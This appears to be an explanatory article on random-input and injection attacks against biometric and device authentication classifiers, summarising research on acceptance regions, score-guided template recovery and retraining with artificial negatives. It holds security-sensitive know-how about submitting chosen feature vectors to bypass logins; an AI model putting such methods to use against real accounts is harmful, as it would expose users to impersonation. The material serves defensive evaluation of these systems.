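# Defending authentication classifiers that accept chosen inputs

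## How chosen inputs reach an authentication classifier

An authentication classifier is a program that decides whether a sample comes from the claimed person or device. The sample can be a photograph of a face, a recording of a voice, a swipe across a touchscreen, the rhythm of someone's walk, or the timing of the packets a computer sends over a network. Some classifiers run once, when someone requests access, while others run continuously in the background, for example to check that the same person is still holding a phone.

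Developers usually test an authentication classifier on samples from real people and report how often it confuses one person with another. These tests leave out an attacker who bypasses the sensor and sends the system data of their own choosing. Defences against this attacker act somewhere along the path from sensor to answer. They make the classifier accept fewer inputs or reveal less in each answer, cap the number of tries, or close the route by which chosen data gets in.

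### One login, step by step

When a user enrols in a face login system, they give it some photographs, and a feature extractor turns each one into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that the classifier uses to make its decision. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) rebuilt such a system, in which a neural network reduces an image of 160 by 160 pixels to 512 numbers. Their touch system describes a swipe with 27 numbers, each measuring a property that an engineer chose, such as the direction of the stroke.

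The system then trains a classifier for that user. It labels the user's vectors "accept" and a selection of other people's vectors "reject", and a learning algorithm looks for a rule that separates the two groups. Some designs skip this training and instead store a reference vector, called the template, and measure each new vector's distance from it.

At login, the user says who they are, typically with a username. The sensor captures a new sample, the extractor computes its vector, and the classifier scores how well the vector fits the claimed user. If the score clears a threshold, the system accepts the login. A system that measures distance accepts when the distance is small enough. Most login systems return only this decision, but some services also return the score.

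Classifiers can authenticate machines as well as people. *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication* (Garcia, Choi and colleagues, 2018) treats device fingerprinting as the same problem. It describes one system that recognises a computer by its USB firmware and hardware timing, and another that uses the intervals between its network packets. These features differ from those of a face, but the classifier still receives a list of numbers and a claimed identity.

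### Three places where data enters

The user interface (the camera, microphone or fingerprint reader) is the route that designers intended for inputs. To use it, an attacker has to put something physical in front of a sensor. Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), guidance for laboratories that certify security products, classes fake fingers of silicone or gelatine as direct attacks. It notes that encryption and digital signatures do not help against them because the deception happens before the input becomes digital. Liveness detection, which looks for signs of a real person, is the kind of defense that belongs on this route.

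A raw-input interface sits behind the sensor, takes sensor data such as an image file or a touch trace, and computes the features itself. Feeding data in at this point or further along is an injection attack. Zhao and colleagues list several ways to inject data. If the classifier runs on a server, a badly configured interface may let outsiders into the authentication pipeline. If it runs in a protected area of a phone, the phone still has to pass sensor readings into that area, and the operating system may include developer tools that play back scripted touches. A tampered replacement part can also inject data, and earlier research showed that a compromised touchscreen controller could insert touches that no finger made. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for government logins, list sensor emulators and compromised endpoints as threats of this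 type.

A feature-vector interface takes the list of numbers directly. The caller is expected to produce them by running the feature extractor, but may not have done so. Sending features instead of raw samples saves bandwidth. An uncompressed colour image of only 60 by 60 pixels takes 10.8 kilobytes, whereas a vector of 512 features can fit into 512 bytes, and the difference adds up in a system that checks its user continuously. Raw sensor readings can also reveal more about a person than a login requires, and extracting features on the user's device keeps that extra information off the server. Zhao and colleagues add that a developer can rent the feature extractor from one company and run the final decision with another.

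Commercial services offer such interfaces. Realeyes' *Face Verification API* documents one endpoint that turns a photograph into a vector of 512 numbers and another that compares vectors and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. By contrast, the verification call in Microsoft's *Face Recognition Operations* takes face identifiers and has no field for vectors supplied by the caller. Neither design is a flaw in itself, but a login system becomes vulnerable when an untrusted party can reach the comparison and the system treats a high score as proof that a camera captured a face.

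The difficulty of reaching the two inner interfaces varies widely between systems. For a fingerprint device, the Common Criteria guidance allows about a month for a person with some hardware experience to locate the input of the feature extractor. An attacker who finds an open interface on a network doesn't need to do that search.

### What the error rates measure

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other people's genuine samples that the system accepts. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of the legitimate user's samples that it refuses. Raising the score threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FRR, and their value when they are equal is the equal error rate (EER). If a system refuses 30 of 1,000 samples from the user and accepts 30 of 1,000 from other people, its EER is 0.03.

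The EER is useful for comparing systems, but operators need not use the threshold that produces it. According to NIST, they usually favour a low FPR, since a wrongly rejected user can try again or log in another way. NIST requires a false match rate (its term for the FPR of a single comparison) of one in 10,000 or better, and recommends that systems wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine comparisons.

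The test behind NIST's figure uses "zero-effort impostors", people who present their own face or finger and claim to be someone else. NIST permits biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, and one reason it gives is that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

The gap is easier to see as a statement about probability. Write $f$ for the classifier and $x$ for a feature vector. Then

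$$\text{FPR} = \Pr[f(x) = \text{accept}], \quad x \text{ drawn from other people's samples.}$$

When $x$ comes from human faces, passed through a camera and a feature extractor, its values cluster in a small part of the space of possible vectors, and the FPR describes the classifier's behaviour there. A program that writes its own vectors can choose $x$ from anywhere in that space. Zhao and colleagues state in the slides for their talk that the FPR indicates the attacker's success if the attacker's inputs follow the same distribution as biometric data.

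Security evaluators have not always kept to that condition. The Common Criteria guidance estimates that an attacker who faces an FPR of 0.1% needs on average 1/0.001 = 1,000 attempts, or about an hour at three seconds each. That is reasonable for a stream of real fingerprints from different people. But the guidance applies the same rate to randomly generated templates sent straight to the matcher, which may not accept them equally often. The guidance itself expects synthetic fingerprint images to need more attempts than real ones, which suggests that the acceptance rate depends on the kind of input. Learned classifiers can accept random vectors far more often than the FPR suggests, in which case the estimate understates the risk.

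### The acceptance region

To describe an attacker who can go anywhere, one has to look at the whole space of inputs. Suppose the system rescales each of its $n$ features to lie between 0 and 1, so that every possible feature vector is a point in the cube $[0,1]^n$. The acceptance region for a given user is the set of points that the classifier accepts:

$$A = \{x \in [0,1]^n : f(x) = \text{accept}\}.$$

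AR is the volume of $A$. The cube has volume 1, so AR is also the chance that the classifier accepts a vector picked uniformly at random.

Zhao and colleagues use a single feature to show how the acceptance rate for random inputs can differ from the FPR. All the user's samples lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 has an FRR and FPR of zero, but it accepts half of all random inputs.

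The acceptance region can also stay large when there are many features, even though the user's own data then occupies a tiny part of the cube. If a user's samples fill no more than half the range of each feature, the box around them has a volume of at most $2^{-n}$, which for the 27 touch features is less than one part in 130 million. A random vector will almost never land near the user's own data, but it can still be accepted. Zhao and colleagues prove this with a data set in which one feature separates the user from everyone else and the remaining features may take any value. A linear classifier can split the cube on that one feature and ignore the rest. Both error rates are again zero, and AR is one half however large $n$ is. Training penalises mistakes only on the samples it has, so the classifier can label the empty part of the cube either way without penalty.

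That example is contrived, as its creators say. Real data rarely separates so neatly, so AR has to be measured in practice. In one face system it was 0.78, against an EER of 0.03. The reverse is also possible. A classifier with a tight boundary around the user may have a very small AR and still admit the user's sibling, whose face falls inside the boundary. Neither number bounds the other, so both should be reported even when one is low.

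For a raw-input interface, Zhao and colleagues measure the raw acceptance rate (RAR), the chance that the system accepts a randomly generated raw input after feature extraction. The acceptance region (AR) is the wrong measure here because the extractor maps the attacker's random images or touch traces to feature vectors that are far from uniformly distributed.

An attacker rarely stops at one try. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

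$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.05$, ten tries succeed with probability $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$, and the first success takes $1/p = 20$ tries on average. The formula suits fresh random vectors against a classifier that stays the same, but not one impostor who shows the same face ten times, because those samples will resemble each other and mostly be accepted or rejected together. Also, $p$ has to be the AR of the user under attack, not the average over users. If nineteen users have an AR of zero and the twentieth has an AR of 1, the average is 0.05, but the attacker gets into the twentieth account on the first try and never gets into the others.

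### What the attacker knows and sees

In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, the random-input attacker knows only the length of the feature vector, the range of each feature and the target's username. The attacker does not need to know whether the system checks faces or gait, and learns nothing from a rejection except that the input failed. The chance of success depends only on AR (or RAR) and the number of tries.

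A guided attacker chooses each input based on earlier answers. The weaker kind of guided attacker sees only the classifier's decisions. Garcia and colleagues model such an attacker as someone who has no information about the target's features but can register their own accounts, and so obtain examples of both accepted and refused vectors. The attacker trains a substitute model on these examples and uses it to choose the next query. A small AR still helps the defender, but it no longer gives the probability that a query is accepted, because the queries are not random.

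The stronger version also sees scores. A score tells the attacker whether the last change brought the input closer, even when both the old and the new input fail. Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploit the Leak*, worked out how much this is worth against a matcher that compares strings. The stored template is a string of $n$ symbols, each with $q$ possible values, and the matcher accepts any string that differs from it in at most $\varepsilon$ positions. An attacker who wants to recover the template of a binary system ($q = 2$) from yes-or-no answers needs, in the worst case, on the order of

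$$2^{\,n-\varepsilon} + n + 2\varepsilon$$

queries. If the matcher returns the distance as well, the order falls to $nq$. For a binary template of 256 symbols, $nq$ is 512.

When the matcher returns only yes or no, the exponential term in the query count comes from finding a first string that it accepts. After that, the attack needs only $n + 2\varepsilon$ more queries. A decision-only interface is therefore strong as long as that first acceptance is hard to find, as it is for a matcher that accepts only a small ball around the template. But an attacker can find an input that a learned classifier with an AR of one half accepts by trying random vectors, so hiding the score protects such a classifier much less than the formula might suggest.

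A system can also leak the score without returning it. Durbet and colleagues point to malware on the server and to side channels, such as the time a comparison takes or the power it draws. A developer whose system returns only "accept" or "reject" may still face a score-guided attacker if that attacker can observe the score between the matcher and the final decision.

### What a defence costs

Under Common Criteria guidance, evaluators should measure how a countermeasure affects both the attack and everybody else. They measure the effect on the attack by the share of accounts it breaks and the average number of comparisons it needs per broken account. In the guidance's example, an attacker breaks nine accounts out of ten, four of them in three attempts each and five in two each, for a success rate of 90% and an average of 2.44 comparisons per broken account. Evaluators measure the effect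 on everybody else by the FPR, the FRR, speed and computing load.

The most visible drawback is that some legitimate users are wrongly refused. At the 5% ceiling that NIST recommends, someone who logs in once a day is refused about once every three weeks. NIST also requires operators to offer an alternative that uses no biometrics, which helps these users but gives operators a second login method to protect.

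Greater accuracy often requires more time and computing. A touch classifier makes fewer errors when it averages several swipes before deciding, but an intruder may already be using the phone during those swipes. Moving the comparison onto a smartcard removes exposed connections, but the matching algorithm must then run on the card's very small processor.

Extracting features on the user's device sends less personal data to the server, but it also creates the feature-vector interface that lets an attacker submit random vectors. Sending the full image removes that interface but gives the server the image. NIST prefers comparison on the user's own device where possible, partly because a central verifier is a target for larger-scale attacks.

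In the Common Criteria example, a one-hour lock after three failures stretches the thousand attempts from about an hour to more than 13 days. But the same lock can shut out an owner with a wet finger. If it applies to the whole account, anyone who can submit three bad samples under the owner's username can also lock the owner out on purpose.

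## Random inputs against sixteen rebuilt biometric systems

The protection an account gets from locking after three failures depends on how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Earlier papers estimated that, for random inputs, this probability either equals the FPR or shrinks exponentially with the number of features. But those papers studied matchers that measure the distance to a stored template. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt sixteen systems around learned classifiers, and many of these accepted random inputs more often than they accepted other people's samples.

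### Rebuilding the systems

The experiment used four kinds of data. The gait set holds phone sensor readings from 30 people who walked, sat or climbed stairs, with 562 features per sample. The touch set holds everyday swipes from 35 people who had borrowed a phone, with 27 features per swipe. The face set holds about 450 photographs of each of 100 people, and FaceNet, a pretrained neural network, reduced them to 512 features per photograph. The voice set holds recordings of 118 celebrities, which another pretrained network converted to 1,024 features each.

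The researchers trained four types of classifier on each data set. A linear support vector machine (SVM) draws a flat boundary between the user's vectors and everyone else's, as far as possible from the nearest vectors on either side. A radial SVM scores a vector by its closeness to selected training samples, so its boundary can curve around a group. A random forest trains decision trees (here 100), each on a different part of the data, and scores a vector by the share of trees that accept it. A neural network passes the vector through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the last layer separates the two groups.

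For each user's model, the researchers used as many samples from other people as from the user, with 70% of the samples for training and 30% for testing. They concede that a larger share of other people's samples might have shrunk the acceptance region, though it would also have made the accuracy figures misleading. The test impostors had also supplied negative examples for training, which favours the defender because it tends to lower the AR.

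In hundreds of dimensions, the boundary that a classifier learns is usually too complicated for anyone to calculate the volume behind it. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the Monte Carlo method, which replaces the calculation with random sampling. They drew $N$ = 1,000,000 vectors uniformly from the cube, submitted them to a user's model and took the accepted share as the estimate:

$$\text{AR} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_j) = \text{accept}].$$

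The standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{\text{AR}(1-\text{AR})/N}$, which is at most 0.0005 here, and the researchers averaged over 50 repetitions. The method is less informative about very small regions. In any one run, a region that fills a millionth of the cube has a 37% chance of containing none of the million vectors. The published averages are also rounded to two decimals, so an AR of "0.00" can mean anything below 0.005, which is 50 times the false match rate that NIST permits.

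### Acceptance at the equal-error threshold

Each cell gives the average EER, followed by the average AR at the same threshold.

| Data | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 0.160 / 0.24 | 0.140 / 0.18 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.215 / 0.20 |
| Touch | 0.325 / 0.49 | 0.265 / 0.41 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.325 / 0.30 |
| Face | 0.050 / 0.15 | 0.040 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.78 | 0.095 / 0.10 |
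| Voice | 0.030 / 0.08 | 0.020 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.115 / 0.08 |

The AR exceeds the EER in nine of the sixteen configurations, though one of the nine, face with a neural network, is effectively a tie, and the paper's discussion treats it as one. The gap is widest for face with a random forest, which accepts about 3% of other people's photographs and 78% of random vectors. The linear SVM has an AR above its EER on all four data sets. For faces, its AR is 0.15 and its EER is 0.05.

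Zhao and colleagues used four classifiers to check their hypothesis that the problem lies in the training data and not in a weakness of any one algorithm. The face results only partly support this. With the same features from the same photographs, one classifier had an AR of 0.01 and another had 0.78, so the choice of algorithm matters a great deal. Still, none of the four did well everywhere. The radial SVM had the lowest AR on faces and voices, yet it accepted 41% of random vectors on the touch data.

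Some users were also much more exposed than the average. In the gait systems, some had an AR close to 1 with an FPR of around 0.2. Voice with a random forest had an average AR of 0.01, but one of its 118 users had an AR close to 1 and two others had about 0.5 and 0.3, which is enough to account for the average.

### Why a stricter threshold often fails

Raising the threshold above the EER setting would do little to keep random inputs out of many of the sixteen systems. With both kinds of SVM and some of the neural networks, the FPR fell towards zero as the threshold rose, but the AR stayed nearly flat. In the gait systems, every classifier except the random forest still accepted a substantial share of random vectors at thresholds that rejected almost all of the user's own samples.

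The geometry of a linear SVM suggests why. Its score grows with distance from the boundary, and real samples from both the user and other people lie fairly close to the boundary, on either side. A random vector can land far out on the accepting side and score higher than any genuine sample. To reject that vector, the operator would have to set the threshold so high that the system would also reject the user.

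Random forests respond better to a stricter threshold. Their score is a vote among trees, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trees disagree about empty space because each has learned from different samples. Requiring near-unanimity therefore rejects many random vectors. In their slides, the AR of the face system with a random forest drops from 0.78 to zero as the threshold rises. An operator could therefore fix this system, which has the worst headline AR, by raising the threshold, though it would then reject the user more often. Lowering the threshold to spare users rejections is dangerous. In the gait system with a random forest, a lenient threshold raises the AR well above the FPR.

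### Why the region is so large

The user's own samples can't explain an AR of 0.78. The earlier bound of $2^{-n}$ on their volume covers samples that fill at most half of each feature's range, and it extends to any other share. Cut the range of each feature into $B$ equal bins and let $\alpha_i$ be the number of bins that the user's samples occupy for feature $i$. The box around the samples has the volume

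$$R^{+} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\alpha_i}{B}.$$

If the samples occupy at most a share $c$ of the bins for every feature, then $\alpha_i \le cB$, each factor is at most $c$, and

$$R^{+} \le c^{\,n}.$$

The paper prints this bound as $c^{-n}$. That must be a misprint, since $c^{-n}$ is larger than 1 for any $c$ below 1 and the whole cube has a volume of 1. The paper's next example, $2^{-n}$ for $c = 1/2$, agrees with the corrected form, $c^n$.

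For the face data, Zhao and colleagues found that the box around a user's samples had an average volume of $5.8 \times 10^{-98}$. A cube of that volume in 512 dimensions has sides of about 0.65, so samples can spread over almost two thirds of every feature's range and still occupy a tiny fraction of the space. The box around other people's samples was larger, but its volume was still only $1.3 \times 10^{-55}$. Almost everything the classifier accepts therefore lies outside both boxes, where there are no training samples.

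Training does not penalize a classifier for accepting inputs from this empty space. When one face feature was divided into 100 bins, one user's photographs occupied 35 and those of ten other people occupied 50, with some overlap, leaving 24 bins empty. Such gaps compound over hundreds of features. The researchers propose retraining with artificial negative examples, which puts samples into the gaps. A matcher that accepts only inputs close to a template already excludes the gaps, and in a side test one based on cosine similarity had an AR near zero.

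The acceptance region also depends on how much the user's samples vary and how much other people's do. When a user's samples vary widely, the classifier has to accept a wide range of values. When other people's samples are very similar, they occupy one part of the cube, and the classifier can exclude them without drawing a tight boundary around the user. Real data mixes these two effects, so Zhao and colleagues separated them with artificial data. They created 50 users with 50 features, drew every value from a normal distribution and fixed the threshold at 0.5.

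In one test, 49 users had a standard deviation of 0.2 on every feature, and the researchers raised the remaining user's from 0.05 to 0.35. This user's AR climbed towards 1, which would cover the whole cube, while their FPR and FRR rose only slightly. The averages over all 50 users barely changed. The other test kept the single user at 0.2 and varied the typical standard deviation of the other users over the same range. When the others varied less than the single user, that user's AR was high even though both error rates were minimal. The AR fell as the others became more varied. All four classifiers behaved this way in both tests.

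Artificial features vary independently, unlike the speed and duration of a real swipe, so these tests are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. They are also harder to check than the rest of the experiment, because the project page, *Acceptance Region*, describes repositories for the work but lists the synthetic data as "coming soon".

In the artificial data, increasing the number of users from 25 to 150 lowered the AR only a little, even though more users supply more varied negative examples. The FPR rose slightly because more people resembled each other.

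### Random swipes and random images

At a raw-input interface, the attacker can't choose the feature vector directly. To measure the RAR, Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 random touch traces and 100,000 random images and ran them through the same feature extractors as the real data. Successive points of a swipe depend on each other, so the random process that generated the traces built each value on earlier ones. They scaled the values to the limits of a phone's sensors and gave each trace 30 to 200 points over half a second to two seconds. Each image was 160 by 160 pixels, with every pixel's colour drawn at random.

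Each cell gives the AR, followed by the RAR, both at the EER threshold.

| Data | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.32 |
| Face | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.09 | 0.78 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

For most of these systems, putting the feature extractor between the attacker and the classifier changed the acceptance rate little. The exceptions were the face system with a random forest, which accepted 78% of random vectors but only 2% of random images, and the face system with a radial SVM, where acceptance rose from 1% to 9%.

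The radial SVM's RAR depends on which side of the decision boundary the random images fall, however little of the cube they reach. Their feature vectors all land in a tiny cluster. The box around it has a volume of $4.7 \times 10^{-390}$, far smaller than the box around an average user's photographs, and it overlapped with the box of only one user. A classifier can reject 99% of the cube and still accept every random image, because they all land in this cluster and no training sample was there to determine how it would be classified.

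This also affects what an attacker gains from trying again. If the cluster is so small that the boundary misses it, a user's model accepts either every random image or none. An RAR of 0.09 would then mean that about nine users in a hundred have models that accept any random image, and further attempts on the other 91 would fail. Zhao and colleagues report the RAR only as an average over users, so it is unclear how close the real systems come to this extreme.

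In the face tests, the researchers skipped alignment, the step in which a face system locates and crops the face, because a random image contains no face to locate. A service that refuses images without a detectable face would probably stop these images before they reached the extractor.

### How many attempts an attacker needs

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, an attacker can impersonate the user "with less than 2 attempts on average". This figure comes from the face system with a random forest, where $1/0.78 \approx 1.3$. By the same calculation, the other fifteen configurations all need more than two attempts. The closest is touch with a linear SVM, at $1/0.49 \approx 2.04$.

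Even for the face system, dividing 1 by the average AR doesn't give the average number of attempts per user. Suppose three users have an AR of 1 and a fourth has an AR of 0.12, for an average of 0.78. The first three accounts open on the first attempt and the fourth takes about 8.3 attempts, so the average over the four is 2.8. A single user with a tiny AR can raise the average number of attempts into the thousands. The claim does hold for an attacker who doesn't care whose account opens and picks a new user at random for each attempt.

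The table shows what different values mean for a single user. Its third column uses a formula from *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (2023) for the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success, $-\log 2 / \log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt.

| User's AR | Average attempts | Attempts for an even chance | Chance of success within three |
|---|---|---|---|
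| 0.78 | 1.3 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 5 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 6,900 | 0.03% |

A lock after three failures does almost nothing for the user in the first row and a lot for the one in the last.

Estimates that use the FPR in the same formula can be far off. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) models an attacker who doesn't adapt to earlier answers, and sets the chance of matching each enrolled user equal to the false match rate. It presents this model as applying to any biometric system. For the face system with a random forest, a rate of 0.03 would predict that an attacker needs 23 attempts for an even chance of being accepted, but an attacker who submits random vectors needs only one against a user with the average AR.

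### Later tests on gait and touch

Mo and Kumar (2022), in *iCTGAN*, repeated the gait experiment with the same four types of classifier. On the original data they found an average AR of 12%, compared with 16% in the 2020 paper. They also tested two new data sets. The average AR was 4.75% for 55 people who carried a phone in their pocket, with a range of 0 to 9.68%, and 7.75% for 40 people who wore a smartwatch, with a range of 0 to 18.9%. So the effect also occurs on new gait data, but it is weaker there and hardly appears in some configurations.

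The evidence for touch is stronger. In *GANTouch* (2022), Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues built systems for 117 people that judged five consecutive swipes at a time. This answers the objection that the 2020 touch systems decided on a single swipe and were inaccurate to begin with. The *GANTouch* systems wrongly accepted 7–12% of other people's samples, depending on the classifier, and 9–27% of the 10,000 uniform random vectors sent to each model.

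They also tried vectors generated from the averages and spreads of swipes in other data sets, and the models accepted 24–34% of them. An attacker with access to public data can therefore succeed more often than AR predicts, without learning anything from the system's answers. AR measures one simple attack, so a defence that lowers AR may not stop this better-informed one.

The two confirmations are not fully independent, because Rajesh Kumar is an author of both papers. Neither covers faces or voices, which included the most extreme case in the 2020 experiment. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (2026) attacked systems that recognise people by their brain waves. Their attacker starts from a real recording, which may come from someone other than the target, and learns from the system's decisions which alterations work. They chose this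 approach because nobody can yet synthesise a particular person's brain signals realistically. A random-input attack doesn't require realism, so Tapal and Bagley's success rates don't show how many random inputs such a system would accept.

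## Retraining with artificial negative examples

Zhao and colleagues add artificial vectors labeled "reject" to the parts of the feature space that have no training data, then retrain the classifier. The type of classifier, the features and the login procedure stay the same. In their tests, this lowered the AR of the face system with a random forest from 0.78 to about zero. It worked less well for some linear classifiers, and it did little against most random images and swipes until the researchers added another kind of negative example.

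### How to make the noise

The defender first computes the user's mean $\mu_i$ for each feature $i$, and then draws noise values from a beta distribution. This is a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with the density

$$\frac{x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. If $\alpha$ is below 1, values pile up near 0, and if $\beta$ is below 1, they pile up near 1. The recipe sets

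$$\alpha_i = |0.5 - \mu_i| + 0.5, \qquad \beta_i = 0.5.$$

When $\mu_i$ is below 0.5, the defender puts the drawn value $x$ in the noise vector unchanged. Otherwise, the defender uses $1 - x$.

If the user's mean on a feature is 0.2, then $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the noise has a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta) = 0.8/1.3 \approx 0.62$, well above the user's values. If the user's mean is 0.5, then $\alpha$ is also 0.5, and the noise is concentrated at both ends of the range and sparse in the middle, where the user's values are.

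| User's mean | α | Mean of the noise | Noise within 0.1 of the user's mean | Noise in the tenth of the range farthest from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 14% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 13% | 20% at each end |
| 0.8 | 0.8, mirrored | 0.38 | 14% | 28% |

Uniform noise would put 20% of its values within 0.1 of the user's mean, so on any single feature, beta noise is only moderately less likely to fall that close. But with 27 touch features, the chance that a beta noise vector comes within 0.1 of the user's mean on all of them is below $10^{-23}$.

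The recipe does not account for how much the user's samples vary, so an erratic user and a consistent one with the same means get the same noise. The noise still overlaps little with the user's samples. The box around a touch user's swipes takes up less than 0.013% of the cube on average, so even uniform noise would land in it only about once in 7,800 draws.

The defender draws as many noise vectors as there are training samples from the user. The new training set is 50% larger than before, with equal shares from the user, other people and the noise generator. Samples from other people and the noise generator are labeled "reject". Each user needs separate noise because it depends on that user's feature means, but the defender doesn't have to collect more data and logins take no longer.

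### Why the labels matter in empty space

Write $p(x)$, $r(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the densities of the user's samples, other people's samples and the noise at a point $x$. With equal thirds, a training sample at $x$ carries the label "accept" with probability

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+r(x)+q(x)}.$$

A classifier that learned these proportions perfectly and always chose the likelier label would accept exactly where $p(x) > r(x) + q(x)$. Without noise, the condition is $p(x) > r(x)$, which doesn't determine the label where both densities are zero, as they are in nearly the whole cube. The density of the beta noise is positive everywhere inside the cube, so the ideal classifier must reject this empty space. The idea is older than its use in authentication. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) explain in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* that a classifier that learns to separate real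 data from artificial data also provides an estimate of the real data's density.

Real classifiers learn from limited data. A gait user has 343 samples on average. Training uses about 240 of them and the same number of noise vectors. The noise vectors are too few to cover a cube with 562 dimensions and $2^{562}$ corners, so the result depends on how the learning algorithm generalises from them, and in particular on what shapes its decision boundary can take.

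### Results for random vectors

Each cell gives the average AR before and after retraining, at the EER threshold.

| Data | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 0.24 → 0.04 | 0.18 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 |
| Touch | 0.49 → 0.01 | 0.41 → 0.03 | 0.23 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 |
| Face | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.78 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.04 |
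| Voice | 0.08 → 0.06 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.08 → 0.02 |

The next table gives the error rates at the same threshold.

| Data | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 0.160 → 0.160 | 0.140 → 0.140 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.215 → 0.170 |
| Touch | 0.325 → 0.340 | 0.265 → 0.265 | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.325 → 0.375 |
| Face | 0.050 → 0.065 | 0.040 → 0.040 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.095 → 0.065 |
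| Voice | 0.030 → 0.030 | 0.020 → 0.020 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.115 → 0.090 |

The random forest did best. Its AR rounds to zero on all four data sets, and its error rates did not change. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, so it can set lower and upper limits around the user's values, and training on the noise leads it to do so.

Zhao and colleagues write that the AR ended below the FPR in every configuration, but in their introduction they give the count as 15 of 16. Their table shows 14. The exceptions are the linear SVM on faces, with an AR of 0.11 against an FPR of 0.065, and the linear SVM on voices, with 0.06 against 0.030. For a face user with the average AR, an attacker who tries five random vectors would succeed about 56% of the time before retraining and about 44% after.

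A linear classifier accepts $x$ when $w \cdot x + b > 0$. Retraining can change $w$ and $b$, which tilts and shifts the flat boundary, but the accepted region still extends from the boundary to the walls of the cube, so the boundary can't close around the user's samples. Because the cube is symmetric about its centre, any accepted region that contains the centre covers at least half the cube's volume. The region therefore can't be small for a user whose samples lie around the centre.

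A linear boundary can separate a user from most of the cube only if the user's samples lie off-centre. That may be why the linear SVM improved so much on touch data. The most extreme swipes in the data set determine how the features are scaled, so ordinary swipe lengths and speeds probably fall near the low end of their ranges. This explanation is untested, and Zhao and colleagues do not examine the difference between touch and face data.

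The averages also hide users whom the noise failed to protect. In the voice system with a random forest, two of the 118 users still had a high AR after retraining, although the average AR rounds to 0.00. With that average, the 118 ARs can add up to at most about 0.59, which is still enough for one user's account to be easy to break into. An operator therefore has to check each user's AR after retraining.

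### What it costs legitimate users

The error rate stayed the same in ten configurations, fell in three and rose in three. It rose by 0.015 for both face and touch with a linear SVM, and from 0.325 to 0.375 for touch with a neural network, the largest increase. Because the FRR and FPR are about equal at this threshold, the touch system with a neural network wrongly refuses about 50 more of every 1,000 genuine swipes and wrongly accepts about 50 more of every 1,000 swipes from other people. The retraining that helps this system reject random vectors therefore also makes it worse at telling people apart.

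All three improvements came from neural networks too. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their face network had too little training data, and the noise may have helped by adding more. The effect of retraining on a neural network's accuracy is hard to predict from these results, since accuracy changed by at least 0.025 on every data set.

### A second test on gait data

Mo and Kumar repeated the retraining on the original gait data and on their two new data sets. They also tried negatives from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces artificial samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained the GAN on other people's gait samples and labelled its output "reject". The table shows the average AR over the four classifiers.

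| Gait data | No added negatives | Beta noise | GAN samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, 30 people | 12% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Phone in pocket, 55 people | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Smartwatch, 40 people | 7.75% | 3.75% | 2.5% |

Beta noise worked about as well on the original data as it had in 2020. On the smartwatch data it cut the average AR by only about half, and the worst classifier still accepted 7.14% of random vectors. The GAN samples did somewhat better on each data set, with a worst case of 3.26%.

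Imitations of other people's samples help, presumably because they increase the number of negatives and because some GAN samples stray beyond the real ones. Perfect imitations would add vectors only where other people's samples already lie, without filling the empty space. Mo and Kumar describe the aim as more variance among the impostor samples, which fits this explanation.

The average of FPR and FRR remained comparable with both methods, except for the neural network on smartwatch data. With GAN samples, that network's average error was 13.7%, much higher than the other classifiers' errors, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

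### Random images and swipes need different negatives

Training on beta noise hardly changed the RAR of most systems with a raw-input interface. Zhao and colleagues therefore added the feature vectors of random images and touch traces to the training data, also labeled "reject". The user, other people, the beta noise and the random raw inputs each supplied a quarter of the new training samples.

| System | RAR before | RAR with beta noise | RAR with both kinds of negative | Error rate before → with both |
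|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, linear SVM | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.325 → 0.345 |
| Touch, radial SVM | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.265 → 0.265 |
| Touch, random forest | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.215 |
| Touch, neural network | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.325 → 0.38 |
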